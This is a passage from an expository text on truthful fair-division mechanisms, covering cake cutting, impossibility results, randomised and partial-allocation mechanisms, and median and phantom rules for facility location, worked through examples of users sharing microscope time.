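Even with a truthful mechanism, agents may not want to disclose their reports. An advertiser that lists the broadcasting hours it wants may reveal the date of a product launch. Salman, Tassa and colleagues (2025), in *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy*, designed a version of Chen and colleagues' mechanism that hides the reports. Each agent splits her start and end times into random-looking shares and sends them to several servers, which can reconstruct the times only if at least half of them collude. The servers carry out the rounds on the shares. In the original mechanism, the pattern of pipes could reveal who wants which interval, so the new version uses one fixed network and keeps its capacities secret. Each agent can learn which hours she receives without seeing anyone else's. The fairness and truthfulness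 guarantees are unchanged, and the agents can run the protocol themselves, without a manager.

### Free disposal as a deterrent

The mechanism leaves time idle only if nobody asks for it, so no useful time is wasted when reports are honest. But truthfulness depends on free disposal, which lets the mechanism leave that time unallocated. Chen and colleagues show this with two agents. Suppose Ada wants 8:00 to 14:00 and Ben wants 8:00 to 10:00. If both are honest, Ben gets his two hours and Ada gets 10:00 to 14:00. Now suppose the manager must allocate the whole day, and gives Ada the earlier half of any unclaimed time and Ben the later half. If Ada reports only 8:00 to 10:00, she gets half of that period, say 8:00 to 9:00. The unclaimed time runs from 10:00 to 18:00, so she also gets 10:00 to 14:00, for a total of five useful hours instead of four.

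With free disposal, the machine would have stood idle from 10:00 and Ada would have had only one hour. The risk of losing unclaimed time stops her from hiding her needs to get a larger share of the contested time. This works only if the manager keeps Ada off an idle machine, which may be hard to justify. The power to exclude people from time they did not ask for also matters when users share the open hours in common.

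*Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* gives land as an example of a resource that nobody can throw away, since an unallocated strip may later cause a dispute between hostile neighbours. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) proves that if a manager must allocate everything and still maximises the product of values, no lie can more than double an agent's value, even with piecewise constant valuations. Ada's lie multiplied her value by 1.25.

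### Two agents who eat from opposite ends

In *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal*, Xiaohui Bei, Guangda Huzhang and Warut Suksompong present a truthful, envy-free and Pareto optimal mechanism that allocates the whole resource between two agents. The first agent starts at the left end of the cake and the second at the right, and they eat towards each other at the same speed, each skipping the parts they did not claim. If one runs out of parts to eat, the other continues alone. When they meet, the first agent also gets any uneaten parts to the right of the meeting point, and the second gets any to the left.

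The mechanism finds the smallest x at which the first agent claims as much time before x as the second claims after x. The first agent gets everything she claimed before x and everything after x that the second did not claim. The second agent gets the rest.

If Ada starts from the left in the example above, Ben jumps from 18:00 to 10:00 because he wants nothing later. Each of them eats for an hour, and they meet at 9:00. Ada gets 8:00 to 9:00 and everything from 10:00, and Ben gets 9:00 to 10:00. Ada now gets five useful hours by being honest, where previously she had to lie to get them.

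If Ada claims an hour she doesn't want, she wastes eating time on it. If she conceals an hour that she would have eaten before the meeting, Ben gets it, and she can eat at most one other hour in the time she saves. If she conceals an hour beyond the meeting point, nothing changes. While she eats, she loses useful time to Ben no faster than she gains it, so she always gets at least half of what she wants.

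The result depends on who starts at which end. If Ben starts from the left, he eats 8:00 to 10:00 while Ada eats backwards from 14:00, so he gets both of his hours and she gets four. The manager could toss a coin for the starting positions. The randomized mechanism would still be universally truthful, since both possible mechanisms are truthful. On average, Ada would get four and a half useful hours and Ben one and a half.

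The same mechanism can divide a chore, such as supervising the laboratory, where each agent dislikes certain hours and does not mind the others. Free disposal would make no sense here, because the manager could cancel the chore. Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong run the mechanism as if the agents wanted the hours they dislike, and then swap the two shares. *Strategyproof and Proportional Chore Division for Piecewise Uniform Preferences* (Francis, 2022) gives a mechanism for any number of agents that is truthful, proportional and Pareto optimal, but not envy-free. Two agents divide the day at a point where each has the same length of disliked time on their own side. Each takes the hours on their side that they do not mind and is excused from the rest, which the others divide by repeating the procedure.

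### Any number of agents with deadlines

For more than two agents who want to receive time, Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong have a mechanism only for wants of the form [0, x]. Such an agent can use any time before her deadline x and none after it. The manager numbers the agents and repeats these steps:

1. Give the agents consecutive intervals of equal length, in numerical order, starting at the beginning of the remaining time. Make the intervals as long as possible without going past anyone's deadline.
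2. At least one interval now ends exactly at its owner's deadline. That agent leaves.
3. Repeat with the others. The last agent gets all the remaining time.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have deadlines at 0.3, 0.5 and 1, so that they want the same parts as in the first example. If they receive equal intervals in that order, each interval can be at most 0.25 long, because Ben's then ends at his deadline. Neither Ada nor Ben can use the remaining time, so Cleo gets it. The agents end up with 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the same amounts as under Chen and colleagues' mechanism.

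But the order of the agents can greatly change their shares. If Cleo comes first, Ben second and Ada third, each agent's first interval is only 0.1 long, because the third must end by 0.3. Ada then leaves with one hour instead of two and a half, while Ben gets two hours and Cleo seven. The allocation is still envy-free, because the remaining agents get equal lengths in each round and an agent leaves only when nothing useful to her remains.

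An agent who reports a deadline earlier than her true one may have to leave while there is still time she could use. If she reports a later one, she can change the allocation only by accepting time after her true deadline, and no useful time remains to make up for it. Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong left open whether a truthful and envy-free mechanism that allocates everything exists for more than two agents with arbitrary piecewise uniform valuations.

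### Three conditions that cannot be added

The dependence on order is unavoidable. Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong proved that no deterministic mechanism that allocates everything between two agents can be truthful and envy-free while satisfying any one of three further conditions. Under free disposal, all three are achievable for piecewise uniform valuations, at least when the agents have deadlines.

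*Each agent gets a single interval.* Suppose both agents have a deadline at noon. One of them, say Ada, gets the first half of the time before noon, and Ben gets everything after that. Now move Ben's deadline to 14:00. He could keep his old share by still reporting noon, so the mechanism must leave it unchanged. If Ada's deadline also moves to 14:00, she must now get the later share. Otherwise she would get 8:00 to 11:00, and with a true deadline at noon she could gain by reporting 14:00. The agents' positions must therefore swap whenever their common deadline moves later. But moving the deadline from noon to 14:00 and then to 16:00 swaps them twice, while moving it directly to 16:00 must swap them once, so no such mechanism exists. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) shows that the single-interval condition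 causes problems even with free disposal if the agents may want every part of the resource to different degrees.

*Only lengths matter.* Under this condition, an agent's value may depend on how much time she alone wants and how much both agents want, but not on when those hours occur. Suppose Ada and Ben both want the same two hours and nobody wants the other eight. Each gets one of the contested hours, and one of them, say Ada, gets at least four of the other eight. Now suppose Ada also wants two of the uncontested hours she received. She could get three useful hours by reporting only the contested two, so a truthful mechanism must give her at least three of the four hours she wants. This leaves Ben with at most one of the two hours he wants.

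If both agents claim all four hours, Ben must get at least two of them. Suppose he really wants only those two. The lengths are the same as when Ada wanted four hours and Ben two, so an honest report again gets him at most one hour. By claiming all four, he gets the two he wants, so the mechanism is not truthful.

In an anonymous mechanism, agents who exchange their wants also exchange the values they receive. Suppose both agents have a deadline at x, and one of them also gets some of the unwanted time just after x. If her true deadline were a little later, at y, she could get all the time between x and y by reporting x, so an honest report must give her just as much. By anonymity, the same must hold for the other agent, so when both deadlines are at y, each agent must get exactly half of the time between x and y. For some y, this must be true for infinitely many values of x, but an allocation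 that cuts the day into finitely many intervals can satisfy it for only finitely many.

The proof about anonymity also settles a question that Chen and colleagues left open. Their mechanism is anonymous in how it allocates the time people want, so no rule for giving away the unwanted time can make it truthful.

### All truthful rules for two agents, and what they cost

Maya and Nisan (2012), in *Incentive Compatible Two Player Cake Cutting*, asked what other truthful mechanisms exist for two agents with piecewise uniform valuations. They begin with a simple case in which Ada wants the first part of the day, [0, a], and Ben wants the last part, [1 − b, 1]. Ada's share must start at the left end and Ben's at the right. The mechanism must also be *non-wasteful*, which means that all the time anyone wants goes to someone who wants it and nobody gets anything else. Every deterministic truthful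 mechanism of this kind has a fixed number θ between 0 and 1 and gives the agents these lengths:

- Ada gets min{a, max{1 − b, θ}}.
- Ben gets min{b, max{1 − a, 1 − θ}}.

Ada can always have up to θ of the day, and Ben up to 1 − θ. Either can have more only if the other does not want it. Suppose Ada wants 8:00 to 16:00 and Ben wants 12:00 to 18:00. The mechanism divides the day at 13:00 if θ = 1/2 and at 15:00 if θ = 0.7. If θ = 1, Ada gets everything she asks for. The mechanism is envy-free only when θ = 1/2, where it matches Chen and colleagues' mechanism.

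No other mechanisms qualify. If Ben's report is fixed and Ada's request grows, her share cannot shrink, because otherwise she would ask for less. It also cannot grow faster than her request, because an agent who wanted slightly less would then exaggerate. Her share therefore changes without jumps and reaches some maximum. If she wanted less than this maximum and did not get all she wanted, she would ask for more. Ada must therefore get all she asks for up to a cap that depends only on Ben's report, and the same is true for Ben. When their requests overlap, the two shares must also fill the day exactly, and only the caps given above make this possible.

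When the agents may want any parts of the day, there are more truthful mechanisms. One example is the mechanism in which agents eat from opposite ends, which no single θ describes. Maya and Nisan proved that the additional mechanisms cannot improve any worst-case guarantee that depends only on the lengths of the agents' wants and shares. For every non-wasteful truthful mechanism in the general case, the simple case has one that performs at least as well.

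They used this to calculate how much welfare is lost by requiring truthfulness. Welfare here is the sum of the two agents' values, scaled so that each agent values everything they want at 1 in total. No truthful mechanism for two agents can guarantee more than 1/(8 − 4√3), or about 93%, of the highest possible welfare. A separate proof extends this bound to mechanisms that use chance or leave idle some time that an agent wants.

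That proof starts with two agents, Ada and Ben, who both want the whole day. One of them, say Ada, gets at most half of it on average. Now suppose Ada wants only the first 73% of the day, until about 15:19. The mechanism still cannot give her more than half the day, because then she could gain by reporting this shorter period when she wanted the whole day. At best, she gets five of her 7.32 hours, worth 0.683 to her, and Ben gets the other five, worth 0.5 to him, for a total of 1.183. Welfare would be highest if Ada got everything she wants and Ben got the remaining 27% of the day, for a total of 1.268. The mechanism therefore achieves at most about 0.93 of the highest possible welfare.

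Chen and colleagues' mechanism always achieves at least this 93%, so no truthful mechanism for two agents has a better guarantee. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had earlier found the same percentage for envy-free allocations when truthfulness is not required. A manager who already insists on envy-freeness between two users can therefore also require truthfulness without lowering the welfare guarantee.

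## Why truthful fair division fails in general

The truthful mechanisms for piecewise uniform valuations do not cover an agent who values some useful hours more than others. If Ada's samples fade during the day, for example, she may prefer the morning to the afternoon. Chen and colleagues asked whether any deterministic mechanism for piecewise constant valuations is truthful and envy-free, or at least truthful and proportional. Neither kind of mechanism exists, but the question stayed open for about a decade.

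The difficulty comes from *breakpoints*, the times at which an agent's value per hour changes. Suppose the manager divides the day into a morning block (8:00 to 13:00) and an afternoon block (13:00 to 18:00) before seeing any reports, and gives each of two users half of each block. This rule is truthful because the reports have no effect, and it is envy-free as long as neither user's value per hour changes within a block.

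In cake cutting, however, the manager learns the blocks from the reports. Suppose Ada truthfully reports a breakpoint at 13:00, Ben reports none, and Ada always gets the earlier half of each block. She receives 8:00 to 10:30 and 13:00 to 15:30. She values each morning hour at 1 and each afternoon hour at 0.5, so her share is worth 3.75 to her, half of her total of 7.5. If she instead claims to value all hours equally, there is only one block, and she gets the whole morning, worth 5. Menon and Larson point out that a mechanism for cakes must guard against lies about the breakpoints as well as the values between them. Positive results for goods fixed in advance therefore may not carry over to cake cutting.

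### Partial answers

Researchers first ruled out mechanisms with some additional property. Pareto optimality was already hopeless, because a 1996 result by Schummer on fixed divisible goods implies that every truthful and Pareto optimal mechanism is a dictatorship. Menon and Larson therefore considered the weaker condition of non-wastefulness. They proved that even this is incompatible with truthfulness and any positive guarantee of fairness. With two agents, the argument has three steps:

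1. Ada and Ben both value all ten hours equally. Suppose Ada gets the morning and Ben the afternoon.
2. Now Ada wants only the morning. She could get all of it by claiming to want the whole day, so a truthful mechanism must give it to her. Ben gets the afternoon.
3. Ada still wants only the morning, but Ben now values the morning at 99% of his total and the afternoon at 1%. A non-wasteful mechanism gives him the whole afternoon, because nobody else wants it. If it guarantees him more than 1% of his total, it must also give him part of the morning. But then in step 2, where Ben values all hours equally, he would gain by submitting this report, because it gets him more than five hours.

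Replacing 1% with a smaller number rules out any smaller guarantee. The impossibility also holds when truthfulness and fairness are slightly relaxed. If no agent can gain more than ε₁ by lying and each of n agents always gets at least 1/n − ε₂, a non-wasteful mechanism can exist only when 3ε₁ + ε₂ is at least 1/n.

Menon and Larson also considered mechanisms that give each agent a single interval. For two hungry agents, no proportional mechanism of this kind can limit the gain from lying to a fixed amount below half of the cake's value. Half is the most anyone can gain under a proportional mechanism with two agents, so requiring single intervals removes all protection against lies. Their modified Even–Paz protocol limits the gain to a quarter, but it may give an agent two separate pieces.

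Bei, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Cake Cutting*, proved further impossibility results for truthful and envy-free mechanisms. One concerns mechanisms whose allocations depend only on the lengths of the periods agents want, not on when those periods occur. Another concerns mechanisms in which agents report in turn, so later agents can adapt their reports to earlier ones. These results did not rule out a mechanism that wastes some time, gives agents disconnected pieces, depends on when the wanted periods occur and collects all the reports at once.

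### The impossibility theorem

Bu and colleagues proved that no such mechanism exists. For piecewise constant valuations, no deterministic mechanism is truthful and proportional, even if all of the following hold:

- There are only two agents.
- Both are hungry.
- The mechanism may leave any part of the cake unallocated.

The theorem also covers envy-free mechanisms that allocate the whole cake, since they are proportional. It holds no matter how much computing time a mechanism uses.

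The proof goes through six situations. In the first five, truthfulness and proportionality leave only one possible allocation, apart from the choice of labels, and in the last they leave none. Each user has three possible valuations, shown here as values per hour:

| | 8:00–10:30 | 10:30–13:00 | 13:00–15:30 | 15:30–18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, flexible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ada, prefers the afternoon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
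| Ada, needs the early morning | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ben, flexible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, needs the afternoon | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, avoids the late morning | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

1. *Both are flexible.* Each needs half of the day, so each gets five hours. Say that Ada gets the morning and Ben the afternoon.
2. *Ada is flexible and Ben needs the afternoon.* Ada still needs five hours, which leaves Ben at most five. He could get the whole afternoon by claiming to be flexible, and no other five hours are worth as much to him. So he must get the afternoon, and Ada gets the morning.
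3. *Ada prefers the afternoon and Ben needs it.* Ada cannot get more than five hours, because a flexible Ada would then claim to prefer the afternoon. If she got less than half of the afternoon, she would need two morning hours to replace each hour she lost, and her total would exceed five hours. If she got more than half of it, Ben would need 100 morning hours to replace each hour he lost, and taking them would push Ada below her fair share. So each must get exactly half of the afternoon, and their fair shares then require exactly half of the morning each. Say that Ada gets 8:00 to 10:30 and 13:00 to 15:30.
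4. *Ada needs the early morning and Ben needs the afternoon.* Ada still cannot get more than five hours, for the same reason. By claiming to prefer the afternoon, she could get 8:00 to 10:30 and 13:00 to 15:30, which are now her best five hours. She must therefore get exactly these, and Ben gets the rest, worth 2.525 to him.
5. *Ada is flexible and Ben avoids the late morning.* Ada needs five hours. Ben could get the whole afternoon by claiming to need only that, and these are his best five hours. So he gets the afternoon again, and Ada gets the morning.
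6. *Ada needs the early morning and Ben avoids the late morning.* Ada could get the whole morning by claiming to be flexible, and it is worth 2.525 to her. Everything outside 8:00 to 10:30 is worth only 0.1 to her in total, so she must get at least 2.425 of these two and a half hours. Ben can have the remaining 0.075 hours, less than five minutes.

But Ben needs much more of the early morning than that. His fair share is 3.75, half of his total of 7.5. He cannot get more than 2.525 hours of the afternoon, because otherwise a Ben who needs only the afternoon would gain in step 4 by claiming to avoid the late morning. The late morning is worth at most 0.025 to him. So he must get at least 1.2 from the early morning, which takes more than an hour and twelve minutes.

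The clock times are only labels. "The morning" can be any five hours the mechanism gives Ada in step 1, however scattered, and "the early morning" is the half of these that she gets in step 3. If each user had to receive a single interval, the proof could stop at step 3, because two separate intervals cannot each contain half the morning and half the afternoon. *Chore Cutting* (Sanpui, 2023) adapts these three steps to dividing unwanted tasks.

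### How far the theorem reaches

A manager might accept slightly less than a fair share for each user. Bu and colleagues showed that with two agents, no truthful mechanism can guarantee each of them 97.4031% of a proportional share, or about 48.7% of the whole. They do not know whether a much lower guarantee is possible. If the agents are hungry, the manager can give everyone something of value by ignoring the reports and giving each user an equal length of time. If they may not be hungry, it is not known whether a truthful mechanism can always give everyone a positive value. The truthful mechanisms that Bu and colleagues could name are unappealing. In one, the agents vote between two allocations fixed in advance, and some of them may get nothing they want.

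Coarser reports do not help much either. Suppose agents can report only the levels 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. A truthful mechanism exists for k = 1, where valuations are piecewise uniform, but the impossibility still holds for k = 3 or more. Bu and colleagues left open the case k = 2, in which an hour is useless, useful or twice as useful.

They also left open whether a mechanism exists for some fixed number of agents above two, although they conjecture that none does. The proof does not extend in the usual way, by adding agents who want only a separate part of the cake, because each additional agent lowers the proportional threshold. With three agents, Ada and Ben each need only a third of the value instead of half, so the steps above no longer determine their shares.

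Requiring only that honesty be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest, does not help either. Any report Ben might submit could be his true valuation, so if Ada can gain by lying when Ben's report is false, she can also gain by lying when the same report is true. For direct reports like these, the Nash condition is therefore equivalent to truthfulness.

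### Random assignment

The theorem concerns deterministic mechanisms. Mossel and Tamuz (2010), in *Truthful Fair Division*, avoid it with a simple lottery, which Chen and colleagues found independently. The mechanism divides the cake into n pieces that every agent values at exactly 1/n according to the reports, and then assigns the pieces at random. For arbitrary valuations, a theorem by Jerzy Neyman guarantees that such pieces exist but gives no method for finding them. For piecewise constant valuations, the manager can construct them directly:

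1. Cut the day at every breakpoint that anyone reports.
2. Cut each of the resulting intervals into n equal parts.
3. Form the first piece from the first part of every interval, the second piece from the second part of every interval, and so on.
4. Give each agent one piece, with every assignment equally likely.

An honest agent's value per hour is constant on each interval, so each piece is worth 1/n to her and she envies nobody in any outcome. If she lies, the pieces may differ in value to her, but a random piece is still worth 1/n on average, as in Brânzei and Miltersen's randomised protocol.

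Lying therefore cannot raise her average, but it may expose her to risk. Without the lottery, Ada got the morning for certain by concealing her breakpoint at 13:00. With the lottery, the same lie gives her either the morning, worth 5, or the afternoon, worth 2.5. Her average is 3.75, which she would have got for certain by being honest.

This mechanism is truthful only in expectation, because Ada would lie if she knew the result of the draw in advance. No universally truthful mechanism can be proportional in every outcome, because it would be a lottery over deterministic mechanisms that are both truthful and proportional, and the impossibility theorem rules those out.

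The main drawback is lost welfare. If Ada wants only the morning and Ben only the afternoon, each gets half of what they want when both could have all of it. With n agents whose wants do not overlap, the sum of their values is 1 instead of n. The mechanism can also give each user a short slot in every interval between breakpoints, which would be inconvenient for anyone running a long experiment. Bu and colleagues add that agents may not be indifferent to risk and that a trustworthy source of randomness can be costly.

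Mossel and Tamuz partly recover the lost welfare. Their second mechanism draws a complete division at random, with one piece for each agent. If every agent reports that her piece is worth more than 1/n, the division stands. Otherwise, the mechanism returns to the equal pieces. A lie can only block a division that would have given the agent more than 1/n, or let through one that gives her 1/n or less. If at least two agents have different valuations, an acceptable division is drawn with positive probability, so every honest agent expects more than 1/n. However, this probability may be very small.

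Randomness also helps when the manager cannot split sessions. An agent's *maximin share* is the most value she can guarantee herself if she divides the sessions into n bundles, one per agent, and receives the worst one. With two agents and ten sessions, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee each agent more than a fifth of her share. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) gives a randomised mechanism that guarantees every agent a sixth of her share in every outcome, however many agents and sessions there are. Each agent names her n − 1 favourite sessions. Her chance of getting any session is 1/n, plus another 1/n if she named it, minus 1/(n(n − 1)) for each other agent who named it. Her report affects her own chances only by adding 1/n for each session she names, so she does best by naming her true favourites. The harder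 part is assigning whole sessions with exactly these probabilities while giving every agent at least a sixth of her share each time.

### Values that only fall

In some applications, all the agents' values change in the same direction. Every advertiser, for example, prefers a place near the top of a web page, although some care more than others. For such monotone valuations, Bu and colleagues found a deterministic mechanism that is truthful and envy-free and allocates the whole cake. If values never rise during the day, it works as follows:

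1. Number the agents. Cut the day at the first agent's breakpoints and give her the last 1/n of each interval.
2. Cut the remaining time at the second agent's breakpoints and give him the last 1/(n − 1) of each remaining interval.
3. Continue in this way. The final agent gets everything that is left.

Suppose Ada goes first and values each morning hour at 1 and each afternoon hour at 0.5. She gets 10:30 to 13:00 and 15:30 to 18:00, worth 3.75, exactly half of her total. Ben gets the earlier half of each interval, so he gets at least half of his own total. If Ada conceals her breakpoint, she gets 13:00 to 18:00, worth only 2.5.

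In general, an agent's report affects only where the manager cuts the time that remains when her turn comes. She gets the least valuable end of each interval, so no set of cuts can give her more than an equal share of that time. Cutting at her true breakpoints gives her exactly that share.

The mechanism works only if the manager knows the direction of change and refuses any report that contradicts it. It is not Pareto optimal, and it favours agents who come later. Ada gets exactly half however much her valuation differs from Ben's, while Ben may get much more. The three-step argument against non-wasteful mechanisms works even when valuations are monotone with a single breakpoint, so truthfulness and non-wastefulness together still rule out any positive guarantee of fairness.

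### Lies that carry a risk

In cut and choose, a cutter who lies risks ending up with less than half. Bu and colleagues used this risk to define two weaker forms of truthfulness. A mechanism is *risk-averse truthful* if every lie that could raise an agent's value could also lower it, depending on the others' reports. It is *proportionally risk-averse truthful* if it is proportional and every potentially profitable lie could leave the liar with less than 1/n of the cake's value.

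Some well-known procedures fail this test. In the *moving-knife procedure*, a knife moves along the cake from the left until the piece behind it is worth 1/n of the whole to one of the n agents. That agent takes the piece and leaves, and the knife continues for the others. Suppose three users share the microscope and Ada values all hours equally. She can falsely report that the first 100 minutes are worth 50% more than average per hour and the next 100 minutes 50% less. Any interval worth a third of the day under this report is at least a third of the day long, so she never loses by lying. If another user takes the first 67 minutes, she may get 3 hours and 53 minutes instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes.

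Bu and colleagues' own mechanism splits every interval between breakpoints equally, but rotates the order of the agents from one interval to the next. With two users, Ada and Ben, Ada gets the earlier half of the first interval, the later half of the second, and continues alternating. If she conceals her breakpoint at 13:00 and Ben has none, she gets the whole morning, worth 5 instead of 3.75. But if Ben has a breakpoint at 9:00, she gets 8:00 to 8:30 and 13:30 to 18:00, worth only 2.75. The mechanism is envy-free and proportionally risk-averse truthful. But an honest agent always gets exactly 1/n of her total value, so a lie can improve her best possible outcome, which makes the mechanism obviously manipulable in the sense used for cut and choose.

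The standard assumes that a liar knows nothing about the other reports. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure how much she would need to know. A mechanism's *RAT-degree* is the smallest number of other agents whose reports, if known, could give someone a safe lie, meaning one that might help her and cannot hurt her. A truthful mechanism allows no safe lie however many reports she knows, so its degree is defined as n, the number of agents. A mechanism that allows safe lies without any knowledge of the other reports has degree 0. One example is an auction in which the highest bidder pays her own bid, because bidding slightly less than the item is worth to her can never hurt her.

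The rotating mechanism has degree n − 1. Even if Ada knows every report except Cleo's, Cleo's breakpoints could shift the rotation and give Ada the less valuable side of a breakpoint she concealed. This is reassuring in a large group of strangers, but with two users Ada needs to know only Ben's report, and colleagues who share a microscope may know each other's schedules well.

Another approach assumes that agents have beliefs about each other and requires honesty to be best on average under those beliefs. *Getting More by Knowing Less* (2023) gives a deterministic proportional mechanism that meets this requirement for any number of agents. The beliefs must be "neutral", which roughly means that agents don't expect any part of the cake to be in more demand than another. The agents arrive one at a time, and those already present cut their pieces into small parts of equal size and value to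 share with the newcomer. Bu and colleagues had avoided this approach because they saw no natural way to assign probabilities to piecewise constant valuations.

A manager can also accept that agents may benefit from lying, but limit how much they gain. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* includes an envy-free mechanism for two agents in which no lie can raise an agent's value by more than a third. Bu and colleagues object that an agent who can gain a little will still lie, which makes the outcome hard to predict. The gain may disappear in a large population. Bei and colleagues showed that if a market consists of copies of the same agents, honesty approaches a Nash equilibrium as the number of copies grows.

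### Throwing time away

The last escape punishes agents by discarding part of what they would have received. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, do this for divisible goods that are fixed in advance, such as the morning and afternoon blocks. Their benchmark is the *proportionally fair* allocation, which maximises the product of the agents' values. Choosing this allocation directly is not truthful. Their *partial allocation mechanism* computes it and then lets each agent keep only a fraction of her share:

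1. Find the proportionally fair allocation x for all the agents.
2. For each agent i, find the proportionally fair allocation x⁻ⁱ that would result without her.
3. Give agent i the fraction fᵢ of every part of her share in x, where fᵢ is the product of the other agents' values under x, divided by the product of their values under x⁻ⁱ.

In symbols, with all agents weighted equally,

fᵢ = ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ Vⱼ(x) / ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ Vⱼ(x⁻ⁱ).

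Suppose Ada values the morning at 9 and the afternoon at 1, and Ben has the opposite values. The proportionally fair allocation gives Ada the morning and Ben the afternoon. Ben's share is worth 9 to him, and without Ada he would have the whole day, worth 10. Ada therefore keeps 9/10 of the morning, or four and a half hours, worth 8.1. By symmetry, Ben keeps 9/10 of the afternoon. The machine is idle for one hour, but each person still gets much more than the 5 they would get from splitting each block equally.

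The fraction works like a monetary payment for the loss an agent causes the others. Ada's final value is fᵢ · Vᵢ(x), which equals the product of everyone's values under x divided by a number she cannot influence. If she is honest, the mechanism chooses x to maximise this product, so she cannot gain by lying.

Each agent keeps at least 1/e, about 36.8%, of her proportionally fair value, however many agents there are. When she leaves, the others' percentage gains under proportional fairness add up to at most 100%. The product of their values grows most when these gains are equal and total 100%, by a factor of (1 + 1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹. She therefore keeps at least the reciprocal of this factor, which is 1/2 when n = 2 and 4/9 when n = 3. Cole and colleagues also proved that no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than (n + 1)/(2n) of the proportionally fair value, which is 3/4 for two agents and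 approaches 1/2 as n grows.

The partial allocation mechanism is envy-free when values add up across goods, but it may not be proportional. If Ada and Ben both want only the morning, the proportionally fair allocation gives them half each, and each then keeps half of that. They get 75 minutes each, and half of the morning is wasted. Splitting every block equally is also truthful and would give them twice as much. But equal splitting guarantees only 1/n of the proportionally fair value, so the partial allocation mechanism has the better guarantee for three or more agents.

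Applying this mechanism to a cake brings back the problem of breakpoints. If Ada is to keep 9/10 of an interval, the mechanism must choose which tenth to discard. When she reports her breakpoints honestly, every tenth is worth the same to her. If she conceals one, the discarded tenth may come from the hours she values least, leaving her more than 9/10 of the interval's value. Choosing the discarded part at random makes the mechanism truthful in expectation. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* left open whether a deterministic truthful mechanism for cakes can guarantee any worthwhile fraction of the highest possible product of values.

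## Locating one facility on a line

Truthful rules are easier to find when users share a single time than when they divide the day. As before, an agent with ideal point xᵢ has cost |y − xᵢ| if the mechanism picks y. Suppose Ada now wants the daily run to start at 8:00, Ben at 10:00 and Cleo at 18:00. Their ideal points are 0, 0.2 and 1, so a cost of 0.1 is one hour's difference from the preferred start time.

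### The median and the mean

The median report is 0.2. A run at that time gives Ada a cost of 0.2, Ben a cost of 0 and Cleo a cost of 0.8, so the social cost is 1.0. The mean report is 0.4, and a run at that time has a social cost of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2.

No point has a lower total cost than the median. Ada's and Cleo's costs add up to 1 if the run starts anywhere between their ideal points, and to more if it starts outside them. Ben's ideal point lies between theirs, and his cost is zero there, so the total is lowest there. With more agents, the manager can pair the leftmost with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. The costs of each pair add up to at least the distance between their ideal points, and to exactly that distance at the median, which lies between them. If one agent has no partner, the median is her ideal point, so her cost is zero.

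With an even number of agents, every point between the two middle reports is optimal, and Procaccia and Tennenholtz choose the left of the two reports. Averaging them instead would not be truthful, because with two agents that is the midpoint rule.

The median is truthful because an agent who misreports can only move it away from her favourite point. Cleo can report any time after 10:00 and the run will still start at 10:00. If she reports an earlier time, the run starts earlier, further from the 18:00 she wants. Ben has no reason to misreport because the run already starts at his favourite time.

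The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose a group lies and the median moves to a later time. At least half of the reports used to be at or before the old median, and now fewer than half are, so some member of the group must have moved her report from at or before the old median to after it. Her ideal point is at or before the old median, so the later start is worse for her, and the lie has not made every member of the group better off.

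The mean is easy to manipulate because changing any report moves it. The mean of the honest reports is 12:00, two hours later than Ben wants. If he reports 8:00, it falls to 11:20. If users may name times outside the day, he can report 4:00 and get 10:00. The mean can also have a much higher social cost than the median. If nineteen users want 8:00 and one wants 18:00, the mean is 8:30, with a social cost of 1.9, compared with 1 for the median.

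The median does not depend on how far away the other agents are. If Cleo wanted 10:30 instead of 18:00, the run would still start at 10:00.

### Moulin's theorem

Like the earliest report, the latest report is a truthful choice, and so is the k-th smallest for any fixed k. Moulin's 1980 theorem gives the form of all the truthful rules that are Pareto optimal and anonymous, so that it does not matter who made which report. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, gives a complete proof. For n agents with single-peaked preferences, every such rule has the form

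f(x) = median(x₁, ..., xₙ, p₁, ..., pₙ₋₁),

where the manager chooses the points p₁, ..., pₙ₋₁ before seeing any reports. Kim Border and J. S. Jordan later interpreted these points as the ideal points of "phantom" voters, who always vote the same way. Three users need two phantoms:

| Phantoms | All five points in order | Start of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 1 | 0, the earliest report |
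| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 0.2, 1, 1 | 0.2, the median report |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 0.2, 1, 1, 1 | 1, the latest report |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0, 0.2, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0, 0.2, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 |

Phantoms at the two ends of the day only determine which report is chosen, but a phantom inside the day can itself be chosen. For example, with two phantoms at 13:00, the run starts at 13:00 unless all three users want an earlier time or all three want a later one. In those cases, it starts at the report closest to 13:00. The outcome is never earlier than the earliest report or later than the latest, because there is one fewer phantom than there are users.

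Every phantom rule offers each agent an interval of possible outcomes and gives her the point in it closest to her report. The other agents' reports and the phantoms determine the ends of the interval. Under the ordinary median, Cleo's interval runs from 8:00 to 10:00, the times Ada and Ben reported, and she gets 10:00, the point closest to her report. Her report cannot change the interval, so she does best to report her true ideal.

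It is less obvious that there are no other rules. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, derive the phantoms from the outcomes a rule chooses when every agent reports one end of the line or the other. The argument runs as follows:

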